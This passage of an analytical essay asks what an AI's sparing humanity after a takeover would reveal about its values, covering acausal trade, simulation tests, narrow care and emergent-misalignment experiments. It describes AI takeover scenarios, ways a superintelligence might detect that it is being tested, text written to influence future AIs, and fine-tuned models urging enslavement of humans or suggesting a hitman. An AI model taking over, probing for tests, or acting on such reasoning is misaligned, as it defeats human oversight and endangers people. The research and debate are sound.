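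Running more simulations would not by itself help the survivors win over an AI that simply maximizes expected paperclips. If humanity succeeds in half of all worlds, and each success leads to two simulated takeovers, then two-thirds of the AIs that take over are in simulations. More simulations would raise that share, but the survivors would have to reward more AIs. For this AI the two effects cancel out, and its choice depends on the total reward the survivors give multiplied by how often they survive. Given Matolcsi's figure for a year's delay, the survivors must give up about a millionth of their universe if humanity succeeds in 1% of worlds, and about 1% of it if humanity succeeds in one world in a million. If Soares's 75 coin tosses are right, they would need more than their whole universe.

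For this reason Soares thinks the simulations add nothing to the underlying trade. Matolcsi agrees about ideal reasoners, but wants to run the simulations anyway because the first AI to take over may not be one. It might follow causal decision theory, in which case it would ignore someone's promise to make paperclips in another branch. But it would take the possibility of being in a simulation seriously, since sparing the humans there would cause the simulation's makers to reward it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives this caution some support by arguing that agents with acausal decision theories will not necessarily acquire more resources than others, so the AI that ends up in charge may well not have one.

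Soares also doubts that a simulation would fool a superintelligence, because the real world contains vastly more computing power than humans could put into a fake one. A superintelligence could look for signs of that power, for instance by solving problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Matolcsi concedes this about simulations run by present-day humans. He relies instead on descendants with the resources of whole galaxies, and on testing AIs while they are still young. An AI that starts running experiments to find out whether it is in a simulation fails the test.

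Soares asks why the makers of even a convincing simulation would reward mercy, when they could just as well reward an AI for pursuing its own goals skilfully or for making corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that an AI looking at Earth on the eve of superintelligence would ask who might want to simulate that moment, and humanity's descendants would be an obvious guess. He published his essay partly so that a future AI would read it and find this guess more plausible. *Message to Any Future AI* similarly includes ideas meant to make an AI suspect that it is in a simulation, perhaps one with many levels, that is testing its benevolence.

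Soares and Matolcsi never settled how confident the AI should be that it is real. Soares argued that the survivors could simulate only a tiny sample of all the AIs that might plausibly exist, so any particular AI should think it far more likely that ordinary physics had produced it. Matolcsi replied that the AI has no better idea than the simulators of which plausible worlds are real. He argued that the strength of gravity and the name of its creator would surprise the AI equally whether it was real or simulated, so they should not change its mind. They eventually offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide.

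The scheme could also fail for less philosophical reasons. The AI might dismiss talk of simulators as nonsense, as many shrewd people would, and keep Earth for itself. Or it might want something so horrible that no decent civilization would reward it with planets.

### While humans are still useful

An AI that has just taken over may need humans as allies and as workers to run power stations, repair machines and supply factories. Under any of these decision theories, it would have good reason not to kill the people it needed.

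An AI that spared humans because it needed them might not need them for long. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, disputes the hope that comparative advantage would protect us indefinitely. According to this economic principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky objects that the principle assumes both parties go on existing, and that it does not imply humans could make more out of $77 worth of sunlight than a superintelligence could. Horses could still do some work after engines arrived, but not always enough to pay for their hay, and people sent many of them to the glue factory.

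Institutions such as property law might outlast the need for human labour. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi accepted the host's scenario in which AIs work alongside humans under human property law for decades. Eventually the AIs do all the work, and people live on income from the land and companies they still own. This scenario involves no takeover, and an AI that had seized everything by force would already have broken the habit of respecting human property.

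Usefulness therefore explains much better why people might survive for a year after a takeover than for a million years. It could still keep us alive until the AI had thought about aliens and simulations.

### If indifferent AIs spare us too

Trade, insurance and usefulness weaken the inference from sparing to humanlike values because they give an AI without such values equally good reason to spare us. The more reliable these rewards are, the less we learn from being spared. If indifferent AIs would spare us as readily as AIs with humanlike values, the likelihood ratio is 1, and being spared is no evidence of which kind we have. If only half of the indifferent AIs found the rewards convincing, the ratio would be at most 2, so being spared would at most double the odds that the AI has humanlike values.

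Treating us well might not reveal much either. Matolcsi would give 10 planets to an AI that simply left people alone, but only two to one that kept some human population alive and free after killing many others. He would add up to 10 more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants did not really object to. An AI that wanted all 20 planets would have to predict what kindhearted people would approve of, and act on it. It could cure diseases and rescue animals from suffering just to earn the planets, without caring about either.

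Matolcsi expects an AI to become more and more confident that it is not in a simulation as it spreads across a universe that nobody would bother to simulate in full. By then it will already have rewritten its own code to protect us, so it could go on sparing humanity for a billion years, long after it stopped expecting a reward for doing so.

An AI might even leave humanity nearly all of the universe without valuing anything that humans value. If it cared only about its own survival, it would have little use for distant galaxies, and Matolcsi would offer it survival instead. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals. It would get a 50% chance if it merely spared us, and at most a 25% chance if it harmed us needlessly.

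### Could trade affect the other galaxies?

An AI that considers the wishes of distant agents when deciding what to do with Earth might also consider them when deciding what to do with a galaxy. If so, we could learn something about its plans for the rest of the universe from finding out that it spared us because of a trade.

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) considers this sort of influence at the largest scale. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at that scale, which might include advanced civilizations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, since we may be in a simulation and the universe may be infinite. It could influence places it cannot reach by adjusting what it does in its own territory to how it expects others to behave in theirs. Bostrom thinks this kind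 of acausal trade might have produced something like a shared set of cosmic norms.

A superintelligence would be better than we are at working out what these norms require and why following them might be in its interest. Bostrom suggests that a "good cosmic citizen" might be free to use "a certain portion" of its resources for idiosyncratic purposes. He was writing about what humans should build, and did not discuss what an AI's sparing humanity would reveal. But if an AI spared us because it followed such norms, it might also keep only some of its galaxies for paperclips and run the rest partly for others' benefit.

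One version of acausal trade would give human values a share directly. Suppose humanity had a 1% chance of building an AI that shared its goals. The AIs that won in the other 99% of cases could give human values 1% of the weight in everything they did, and in return the humans who succeeded could give the AIs' values 99% of the weight. An AI with four billion galaxies would then devote the equivalent of 40 million of them to things that humans value. The two sides would swap equal amounts on average, so they would gain only if at least one of them had diminishing returns, or if they could build things that satisfied both.

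Trade could lead an AI that spares humanity to pursue better cosmic projects too, but this route seems narrow. Traders get only what they pay for, and saving Earth would take a tiny payment compared with the enormous one needed to improve millions of galaxies. Kind civilizations would also have much less reason to pay for those improvements than for our survival. Soares observes that the cheapest places to create flourishing civilizations are those where a friendly AI is already in charge, so distant traders who want more happy people to exist can create them at home. They cannot save the particular people on Earth that way, which gives them a special reason to pay the AI to spare us. An AI could therefore honour every bargain it was offered and still fill nearly all its galaxies with paperclips.

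Preventing something terrible is different, because building happy worlds elsewhere does not undo it. Matolcsi would put conditions on the planets he gives away, including a ban on torturing sentient beings. If an AI had plans he found horrifying, he would offer it much more to give up the worst of them across the whole universe. If other traders share his objections, evidence that an AI traded with distant agents might therefore make a universe full of suffering somewhat less likely, without making a universe full of art or friendship much more likely.

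The cosmic host may not want humanity spared. Bostrom allows that it might consist mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control, and that such AIs might all turn out to want the same thing. An AI that deferred to them would cooperate well with the host but treat humans badly. He also thinks the host may care less about which goals a new AI has than about how cooperative it is and how easily it is satisfied. Human goals are easy to satisfy in this sense, since most of us would much prefer one guaranteed galaxy to a 1% chance of a hundred.

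Why the AI spared us also matters. If it follows causal decision theory and spared us only in case it was in a simulation, it has no reason to consider what distant civilizations want when deciding how to use a galaxy once it is sure it isn't in one. Sparing us for a sale to aliens implies even less about its other goals, because the AI can supply what the aliens want for centuries without adopting their tastes.

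### Kind payers and kind AIs

The other reply starts from Greenblatt's concession that trade can save us only if some powerful beings care enough about people like us to pay for it. The amount they would offer therefore depends on how common kindness is among minds. If kindness is common, many beings would pay, and the AI that took over is also more likely to be kind. Its decision to spare us would then be some evidence that it was kind, even if it spared us for the money.

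Our survival would be weak evidence of how common kindness is if many civilizations could trade for it and one kind civilization would be enough. Suppose, to invent a number, that 10,000 civilizations could offer such a trade. If half of them are kind, at least one will certainly offer it. If only one in a thousand is kind, about 10 will be willing, and the chance of having at least one is over 99.99%. Our survival is therefore about equally likely in both cases, though a randomly chosen civilization is 500 times as likely to be kind in the first. Survival would be stronger evidence if only a handful of civilizations could offer the trade, or if a rescue needed most of them to contribute.

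Greenblatt thinks a tiny fraction of beings might be enough to save us, if they were willing to spend a reasonable share of their resources on it. This makes him more hopeful that someone would, but it also makes our being saved weaker evidence that any particular mind is kind.

The payers may also have become kind through a process unlike anything the AI went through. Greenblatt guesses that evolved life controls perhaps half of all resources, and that evolved creatures care a lot about not being exterminated. They could want to rescue other species because they once feared the same fate. An AI's attitudes come from its training, and the kindness of creatures that evolved around another star is at best indirect evidence about what that training produced. Similarly, if a stranger paid a prisoner's ransom, you would learn little about the kidnapper, though you would think better of the stranger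 and perhaps a little better of people in general.

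## How an AI could care about humans and about little else we value

An AI might spare us because it cares about us, without anyone rewarding it for doing so, and still share almost none of our other values. Such care would be narrow, as many human attachments are. For example, someone can be devoted to an elderly cat without having any view on whether there should be more cats.

Narrow care could take at least three forms. The AI might respect the wishes of any beings already alive. It might follow a rule against killing. Or it might like humans, as one odd preference among many.

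### Respect for those who already exist

Christiano's definition of kindness covers only agents that already exist, and leaves open which new ones, if any, an AI should create. An AI could meet this definition and still turn four billion galaxies into paperclips, as long as nobody was living in them. Christiano opened his exchange with Soares by setting broader cosmopolitan values aside, and said he did not dispute Soares's claim that AIs would not acquire those values by default.

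Nesov describes a similar attitude in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. A superintelligence might aim not to coerce anyone, so some things would persist "by virtue of already existing", even if it could create better ones. In a reply to Christiano, he suggested that the simplest version of such kindness is strict non-intervention. The AI would treat humans and their surroundings as a closed system, give it a fixed allowance of computing power and let it run indefinitely. It would need to know where humanity's territory ended, but would not need an opinion about what makes a life worth living.

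This sort of kindness might still affect other galaxies a little. The AI would be kind to any weak aliens it met, and to any weak minds it made, once they existed. A universe full of suffering would therefore be less likely under a kind AI. But the AI could avoid causing suffering by making no minds at all, or by making ones that wanted nothing except to produce paperclips.

Human kindness rarely leaves others entirely to their own devices. Greenblatt asked a sceptical reader whether humans who met aliens that wanted to keep their planet would do anything to them as bad as killing them. The reader imagined a planet of conscious paperclip lovers whose conventional morality says that everyone, including the children, should become paperclips, and predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention. If the reader is right, humans' respect for other beings is mixed with opinions about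 how those beings should live. An AI that left us entirely to our own devices would be kinder than humans are, in Christiano's sense, but its kindness would resemble ours less and would be weaker evidence that it had absorbed the rest of our values.

### Rules about how to treat others

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith separates two parts of ethics that people discussing AI risk often conflate. (Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips.) One part is about what to do with spare matter and energy. The other is about how to treat agents whose goals differ from yours, and includes rules against killing them, stealing from them or meddling in their homes. Carlsmith mainly discusses how humans should behave, including towards AIs, and leaves open whether AIs would be nice to us. But his distinction also applies to an AI in power, which could have rules about how to treat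 others without sharing human views about what to do with spare matter and energy.

Carlsmith's main example is a group of people who love paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and careful to obey the law, and they spend their own money on boxes of paperclips, which they stack in their garages. They are also cleverer and better organized than everyone else, so they gradually and lawfully become the most powerful group on Earth. They still respect their neighbours, who keep safe and spacious homes, but they turn nearly all of the reachable universe into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, though very different from killing people and taking their property. Without the boxes in the garages, the neighbours could not have guessed from the group's decent behaviour what it planned to do with the universe.

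An AI can follow a rule against killing without wanting anything good for the wider universe. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian, who wants only the greatest total happiness, would have reason to kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient way to turn atoms into pleasure. Suppose one AI wants as much happiness as possible and follows no rules, so it kills us and fills the galaxies with happy minds. Another wants paperclips but will not kill, so it spares us and fills the galaxies with paperclips. If we knew that one of these two had taken over, we could infer from our survival that it was the one that wants paperclips. The example is artificial, because humans both value happiness and object to killing, and an AI that learned from human writing might well do the same.

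How firm the rule is also matters. Many people accept rules against killing that allow exceptions when enough is at stake, and *Being nicer than Clippy* notes that cosmic stakes can easily be high enough. Suppose an AI would kill one person only to gain more than a thousand happy lives. It would then kill eight billion people only to gain more than eight trillion happy lives. A month's delay loses it at least 17 billion stars, so if each star could support 500 happy people, the rule would allow the killing. An AI that spared us because of a rule must therefore have a very firm one, or see little value in what it gives up.

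Even a firm rule may have loopholes. As Carlsmith understands him, Yudkowsky expects that an AI with such constraints would pursue their "nearest unblocked neighbor", the closest thing to what it wanted that they allowed. An AI that could not kill might, for example, store us all as uploads or stop us from having children. It would also have broken other rules already, since Carlsmith's boundaries forbid violently overthrowing governments. Any rule that still protected us would have to be narrower than the decency of the paperclip lovers.

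Rules of this kind might also apply in other galaxies. Carlsmith's boundaries do not allow people to torture others on their own property, and he would extend that protection to digital minds. An AI with the same rules would keep torture out of everything it built, but it might still build nothing good. Carlsmith concedes that a future could respect minimal versions of these boundaries and yet contain no love, joy, beauty or even consciousness. He thinks such things will exist in any quantity only if someone with enough power cares about them.

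### One odd preference among many

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment is not a single scale. An AI that behaves nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. A mostly nice person would give humanity a respectable share of the universe, but such an AI may not, because it could have many reasons for behaving well today that would not apply once it had far more power.

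Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against confusing two kinds of partly aligned AI. One has the full set of human values at a very low weight, alongside other desires, and would start to act on those values once it had satisfied the other desires. The other has a few human values and lacks the rest, so satisfying its other desires would not lead it to act on the full set. They argue that partial success in training would not get human values partially represented in the future, because giving an AI some of our values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight.

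One of their examples is an AI with one drive a little like curiosity and another a little like a wish to conserve things. Observers might call these drives humane. Once it was superintelligent, however, the AI might preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself. It might also spend enormous resources on its strange curiosity without being conscious, filling the universe with an activity that nobody experienced.

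Yudkowsky and Soares expect the editing because preferences interact. People want to preserve nature, but they also dislike suffering. Given enough power, even keen conservationists might remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that cause agony, or at least make sure that larvae burrowing through living flesh anaesthetised their hosts. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them in some ways too. In his 2025 reply to Greenblatt, Soares similarly wrote that other preferences would probably distort any weak preference about humans, and that the people now alive would probably not be the best way to satisfy it. Even if they were, he did not expect the result to be pleasant.

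The supplement then supposes that an AI picks up millions or billions of preferences from its training text, including one for "free people getting what they want". Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this would happen, because they suspect that adopting stray preferences is a human quirk, perhaps linked to peer pressure and our tribal ancestry. Even if an AI did devote a billionth of the universe to this preference, it would have to decide what the preference meant. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous animals.

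According to a footnote, the AI would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven unless it somehow favoured things that humans speak fondly of. If it came to like humans by picking up preferences indiscriminately from human writing, its other preferences would probably concern human subjects too, but they might include things that humans dread. If the liking came from some accident of training, we could infer nothing from it about the AI's other preferences.

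Christiano thinks Soares makes helpful kindness sound much harder to achieve than it is. He argues that people who respect a weaker creature's autonomy don't need to work out its ideal wishes to avoid doing something it would consider as bad as death. Soares feared that the creatures would agree to each small step and end up somewhere they would never have chosen, like teenagers with the power to commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy. This worried him more than helpers who ignored complaints. Another participant replied that a helper who shared this worry could leave the creatures alone. The discussion moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that an AI with more or less random goals would keep humans alive but warp them, rather than kill them.

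Greenblatt counts drastic changes to a person without their informed consent as death, so an AI that warped everyone would not have spared them. If Soares is right about how preferences interact, it would be surprising to find ourselves alive and unchanged. Perhaps the AI kept its concern for us separate from everything else it wanted, as narrow care requires. Perhaps its tastes were so close to ours that it saw nothing to change. Or its other tastes, such as a love of prime numbers, might have had nothing to do with people and so given it no reason to alter us.

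### Whether such care would last

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that kindness to existing beings would survive reflection. He finds it plausible, though still unlikely, that an AI of roughly human ability would care about others in something like the way we do. But he suspects that ideas such as "agent", "weak", "existing" and "preference" are too confused to survive a much deeper understanding of the world, and he compares them to the gods in the sky and the spirits that make plants grow. People who stopped caring about the gods did so because they no longer thought the word described anything real, not because they had become harsher.

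Habryka also expects that an AI that cared about humanlike things would find something it liked better than actual humans. He speculates that a language model's ideal human might be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text. He has the same doubt about himself, and thinks he will more likely than not end up giving the beings who happened to be alive in 2022 no special consideration over others who could have lived instead.

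Christiano took this as a claim more about humans than about AIs, and he did not believe it. He doubted that people would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they had enough time to think. He thought that treating existing and possible beings alike is typical of utilitarians but rare among other people. Habryka answered that impartiality was only one of thousands of ways in which ideas of kindness might differ, and that different minds would arrive at different versions.

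Greenblatt also found Habryka's prediction implausible. He said he might be willing to end copies of himself if he decided the resources had a better use, but he would want to keep alive anyone who objected to dying. He added that many agents would probably make commitments before they finished reflecting, so a preference that would not survive reflection could still have a large influence. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* was less hopeful, giving about a 50% chance that an AI reasoning about its goals would end up maximizing whichever motivation was strongest.

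If Habryka is right and reflection makes kind minds impartial, our survival would suggest that the AI's care is narrow. An AI that cared about minds in general might replace us with minds it thought better, while one stubbornly attached to the people now alive would keep us. Only the general concern would guide what an AI created in other galaxies. On Christiano's view, our survival is weaker evidence of narrow care, because broad values and kindness to existing people could both persist after reflection.

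### Peaches, apples and galaxies

If an AI spared us because it cared about us, we would learn something about the form of its goals, even if we learned nothing about their content. The dispute over peaches and apples under Greenblatt's notes shows why. The commenter argued that a slight preference has no effect if something better is always available, and Greenblatt replied that he meant a kind of care that leads the AI to set aside a share of its resources.

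Suppose, as the commenter did, that the AI could have four billion galaxies but loses one by preserving Earth. An AI with linear returns might value each galaxy of paperclips at 1 and humanity's survival at *h*. It gets 4,000,000,000 if it kills us and 3,999,999,999 + *h* if it spares us, so it spares us only if *h* is greater than 1. If it likes us as much as one solar system's worth of paperclips, *h* is about one hundred-billionth, because a galaxy has roughly a hundred billion suns. This AI kills us, even though it would choose a universe with humans over an otherwise identical one without them.

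Another commenter made a similar point with a rough estimate of how much computing the AI would give up. Keeping one person comfortable might take 100 times their body weight in matter, or about eight tonnes. An advanced computer of that mass could do around 10^39 operations in a second, which would take all of today's computers about three billion years.

An AI with diminishing returns might value its paperclips according to the natural logarithm of the number of galaxies it has. Each doubling of its territory would then raise its score by about 0.69, while losing one galaxy out of four billion would lower it by only 0.00000000025. The AI would therefore spare us if it valued our survival at more than about one part in 2.8 billion of what it would gain by doubling its territory.

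Logarithmic utility can also produce exactly the fixed share that Greenblatt describes. Suppose an AI divides its resources *R* between its own projects, *x*, and humans, *y*, and maximizes (1 − *s*) ln *x* + *s* ln *y*. Its best choice is to give humans *y* = *sR*, however large *R* is. If *s* is a billionth, humans get four galaxies out of four billion, and 40 if the AI discovers that it can reach 40 billion. An AI with linear returns might react to the same discovery by killing us. The delay from sparing us would now lose it 10 galaxies instead of one, so it would no longer spare us if it valued our survival at five galaxies. Greenblatt had this difference in mind when he said that the care he predicted did not depend on the exact size of the cosmic endowment.

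The first commenter accepted that fixed shares describe some human behaviour, and perhaps minds whose parts bargain like members of a parliament, but thought they were a bad fit for a generic AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Someone else called the idea "absolutely bonkers", arguing that a superintelligence as insensitive to scale as humans are would lose many of its general capabilities. That objection seems to confuse preferences with abilities, since wanting only one husband doesn't impair a person's ability to count. Greenblatt replied that a superintelligence might well have nonlinear preferences, including very inhuman ones.

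A more careful critic described two other ways of caring slightly. An AI might give small shares to so many things that ours was too small to save us. If preserving Earth took a billionth of its resources, a trillionth would be 1,000 times too little. Or the AI might choose the best use for each block of resources separately, and helping humans might never quite be the best use. The critic saw no reason to think fixed shares were more likely than either of these. After the discussion, Greenblatt estimated about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough to use more than a ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive.

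The original commenter also distinguished a passing choice from a plan. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI chooses to preserve Earth one time in 10. If a single choice decides the outcome, Earth has a 10% chance. If preserving it takes 10 steps, and the AI chooses afresh at each one, the chance is one in 10 billion. An AI that kept sparing us would therefore have to be acting on something more stable than a whim.

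### One Earth or billions

Neither Greenblatt nor his critics asked what their argument implied about the AI's other projects. If an AI cares only about the final arrangement of matter, has linear returns, and spares us because it likes having humans around, it must value one inhabited Earth more than a galaxy of paperclips. But a galaxy has room for billions of inhabited planets, so the AI would fill the universe with Earths, or with whatever gave it the most of what it liked about Earth.

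An AI that valued each additional human equally would want either no humans or as many as possible. If an AI cares about us but keeps only one planet of humans and uses everywhere else for something else, it must value us in some other way. It may value each additional human less, so that one Earth satisfies most of its interest in humans. It may care about these particular people because of their history, as a collector may want an original painting but not a thousand copies, or it may care about its own conduct.

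The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends that last possibility in a comment on *Being nicer than Clippy*. He thinks an AI could pursue goals well enough to invent technology and improve itself, and still have stable preferences about following norms, because humans do. He disagrees with people who think a very powerful AI must be a "pure consequentialist", whose preferences concern only the state of the distant future. An AI that spared us because it cared would support his view, or at least show that a very powerful AI need not be a linear maximizer. An AI that spared us in exchange for something would support neither conclusion, since a pure maximizer would make the same trade.

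We can't infer from any of this what the AI likes, because the calculations would come out the same if it wanted symphonies, prime numbers or torture instead of paperclips. An AI with diminishing returns might divide the universe among many different projects, but they might not be worth much to us. Byrnes also warns that, other things equal, the distant future will tend to reflect the preferences of pure consequentialists more than those of agents who also care about norms. If several AIs shared the universe, most of it might be filled by an AI other than the one that spared us.

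### Wolves and horses

People already treat weaker creatures something like this. They set land aside for wolves, spend a little of their wealth looking after it, and go on building cathedrals and football stadiums everywhere else. Wolves that could reason might infer from the reserve that humans did not want them to die out and do not put every acre to its most profitable use, but they could not infer that humans build stadiums. People who protect wolves also don't generally want to fill other planets with them. Conservation is the best available evidence that a powerful species can care about weaker ones in this narrow way.

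*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, gives the less comforting example of horses, whose population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. A few of the remaining horses were still useful, and people kept others because they loved them. Knowing about that love would have been very little help in predicting that people would build motorways. Yudkowsky and Soares think even fewer horses would have survived if people could have had artificial ones that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate. Similarly, a commenter on Greenblatt's notes wondered whether some easily made imitation could satisfy an AI's wish for living humans, as a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet.

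The comparison with conservation fails partly because conservation protects species much more than individuals. Wardens sometimes shoot deer for the good of the herd. An AI that conserved humans as we conserve deer could kill billions of people as long as it kept a healthy breeding population. If it spared everyone, it would show a concern for individuals that most conservation lacks, closer to kindness as Christiano defines it.

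Today's nature reserves also reflect the limits of human power. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the mosquitoes and parasites, people would change nature heavily once they could, so a wilderness that survives because nobody knows how to improve it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would leave alone. People also depend on forests and rivers and like to visit them, so some of what looks like care is self-interest. If Nesov is right that a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, and nobody was rewarding it for keeping us, its reserve for humans would be better evidence of care than our nature reserves are.

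Love of nature is somewhat connected to other human values. Many people who protect wolves also value beauty, curiosity and the absence of cruelty, and wolves able to reason about footpaths and viewing platforms might infer that humans enjoy scenery. But an AI trained on human writing could have got some of its values from us, whereas humans did not get theirs from wolves.

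## Evidence from language models on whether values come in bundles

If the common-cause argument is right and training ties an AI's values together, changing one value in a language model should also change others that nobody was trying to change. Researchers can test this prediction. In most of the experiments, they fine-tune a finished model (give it a short course of extra training) on a narrow subject, then test it on something else.

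### One bad habit and its companions

The best-known experiment used bad behaviour rather than kindness. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as asserting that AIs should enslave humans and suggesting a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband. About 20% of its answers to eight test questions were misaligned in this way, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

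Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code but added requests for it, for instance for educational purposes. That model did not change in the same way, so the code alone did not cause the effect. The difference seemed to be the intention behind the answers. Someone who secretly plants a flaw in a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, which isn't true of a teacher who writes the same flaw for a lesson. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips on extreme sports also produced emergent misalignment. So did training on lists of numbers such as 666 and 911, which an AI had written under instructions to be evil.

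The effect even appeared in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been pretrained before the narrow training. That model answered every question with code, so the researchers put their questions inside a web-programming task, and they warn against trusting the exact rates. Still, it gave far more misaligned answers than a copy trained on secure code. The links between its values therefore probably came from pretraining, and care for humans that came from pretraining would bring more other human values with it than care from any other source. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a further sign that the links come from pretraining: they could use a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards.

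One popular explanation is that a model learns to play many characters during pretraining, and later training selects one of them, a helpful assistant. Writing insecure code without disclosing it suits a malicious character better, so fine-tuning on such code moves the model towards that character and its other attitudes. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) describes earlier work that found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. The feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and researchers could increase or reduce emergent misalignment by strengthening or suppressing it. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes a similar result in Qwen2.5-14B. Adding a single direction to the model's internal activity caused up to half of its answers to be misaligned, and removing that direction got rid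 of the misalignment.

If this explanation is right, it supports the view that an AI that cares about humans would have other human values too, because a model that took on a caring character would probably take on much of what such a character cares about.

However, if values came in a very tight bundle, it would be less plausible that an AI spared us because it cared about us. If a model's values all moved together along one line from good to bad, an AI ruthless enough to seize the world would be near the bad end. We would not expect it to care about us, and would have to explain our survival by trade or insurance. To infer humanlike values from our survival, we need a looser bundle, in which an AI can lose its respect for human government but keep its concern for people and, say, its love of music.

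### Similar scores, different vices

The bundle seems fairly loose. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and hostility to humans, using 3,202 test questions instead of the usual handful and leaving out any that overlapped with the subject of the training. Models with almost the same overall score often had very different mixtures of these behaviours. In earlier work they cite, training on insecure code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, whereas training on incorrect advice tended to make them recommend harmful things. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

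If vices can vary this much between models with the same score, virtues probably can too. An AI might be kind but deceitful, for example. So if we learned that an AI cared about humans, we should think its other human values more likely on average, but we wouldn't know which ones it had.

Betley and colleagues also found that their models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, even though they volunteered terrible advice to people who hadn't asked for it. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but usually didn't volunteer such advice. Refusing to help a criminal and wishing people well are therefore at least partly separate in these models, although most people would expect a decent person to do both.

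Costa and Vicente suggest that some of the broad change is a loss of subtlety. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The same character's answers to a repeated question also became less consistent. The models' general knowledge did not measurably decline. Costa and Vicente think harmful training can both push a model towards a darker character and damage its ability to keep characters distinct. A model with this damage might answer many kinds of moral question worse without having acquired a coherent set of bad values, so its failures would be weaker evidence that values come in bundles.

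Some of the published findings may also depend on incidental features of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B by training it on bad financial advice. Training on forty examples of good advice then seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against more bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid reversal disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, and their result casts more doubt on how easily good training reverses emergent misalignment than on whether it exists.

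These experiments also provide very little evidence about what a model would want to create. Betley and colleagues come closest when they ask what the model would do as ruler of the world, but they score the answer only on how harmful it is. A model that planned to fill empty galaxies with harmless paperclips could get the best possible score.

### From animals to people

Fewer experiments have tried training kindness into a model to see how far it spreads. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on a few thousand artificial documents that linked concern for animals with good results. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of compassion for animals. A version trained on questions and compassionate answers scored 40%, but it had seen far less relevant text.

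Although the documents never mentioned humans, models trained on them also showed more compassion for humans than a comparison model trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after a round of ordinary fine-tuning. So concern for one group can spread to another. It may have spread easily here because the documents repeated general phrases such as "sentient beings", which include humans. For the first view to be right, concern for humans would also have to bring with it values such as curiosity or a love of beauty, which is a harder condition to meet.

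The same training made the model more compassionate but did not significantly change its scores for seeking power or for accepting correction. This is roughly the combination one would expect in an AI that would take power but spare humanity. However, the model was small and the researchers ran those tests only once, so they could have missed a weak connection between compassion and the other two traits.

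Later training can also weaken compassion. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a Llama model that already had compassion training and trained it on 5,000 further examples of either helpful answers or programming. Its score on the English questions about animals fell from 60% to 36% after the helpfulness training. After the programming training it was 65%, which is not a significant change. The helpfulness training also lowered the score on questions about whether animals can feel pain, from 83% to 33%.

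Training to please people is one possible source of an AI's care for humans. In this experiment, such training made a model less considerate towards creatures that its users hadn't asked about. An AI that came to care about us mainly through training to be helpful might therefore care about little except the people it was serving.

Seawell and colleagues also gave the models a broader test of moral reasoning. In English, the helpfulness-trained model scored 46% and the programming-trained model scored 72%, so compassion for animals and moral reasoning seemed to decline together. This gap vanished when they added questions in Malay and Hindi, partly because the programming-trained model answered more often in Hindi, which it wrote badly. The gap in compassion for animals, however, persisted in other languages.

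The broader test includes questions about unfamiliar creatures and the welfare of AIs, but it mixes them with many other moral problems. The overall score therefore doesn't measure whether compassion for animals has spread to digital minds. This matters because many of the minds in the galaxies an AI controlled might be digital. An AI that cared only about biological beings could treat us well and still create digital minds without caring whether they suffered.

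### Minds, gods and survey answers

Some beliefs that go together in people also go together in language models. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, asked three small models from Meta and Google how far various things have minds. To estimate the effect of safety training, they removed the internal direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In another version, they added a direction that makes a model more inclined to agree that it is conscious. The models gave these average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10:

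| Mind attributed to | Ordinary models | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added | Human respondents |
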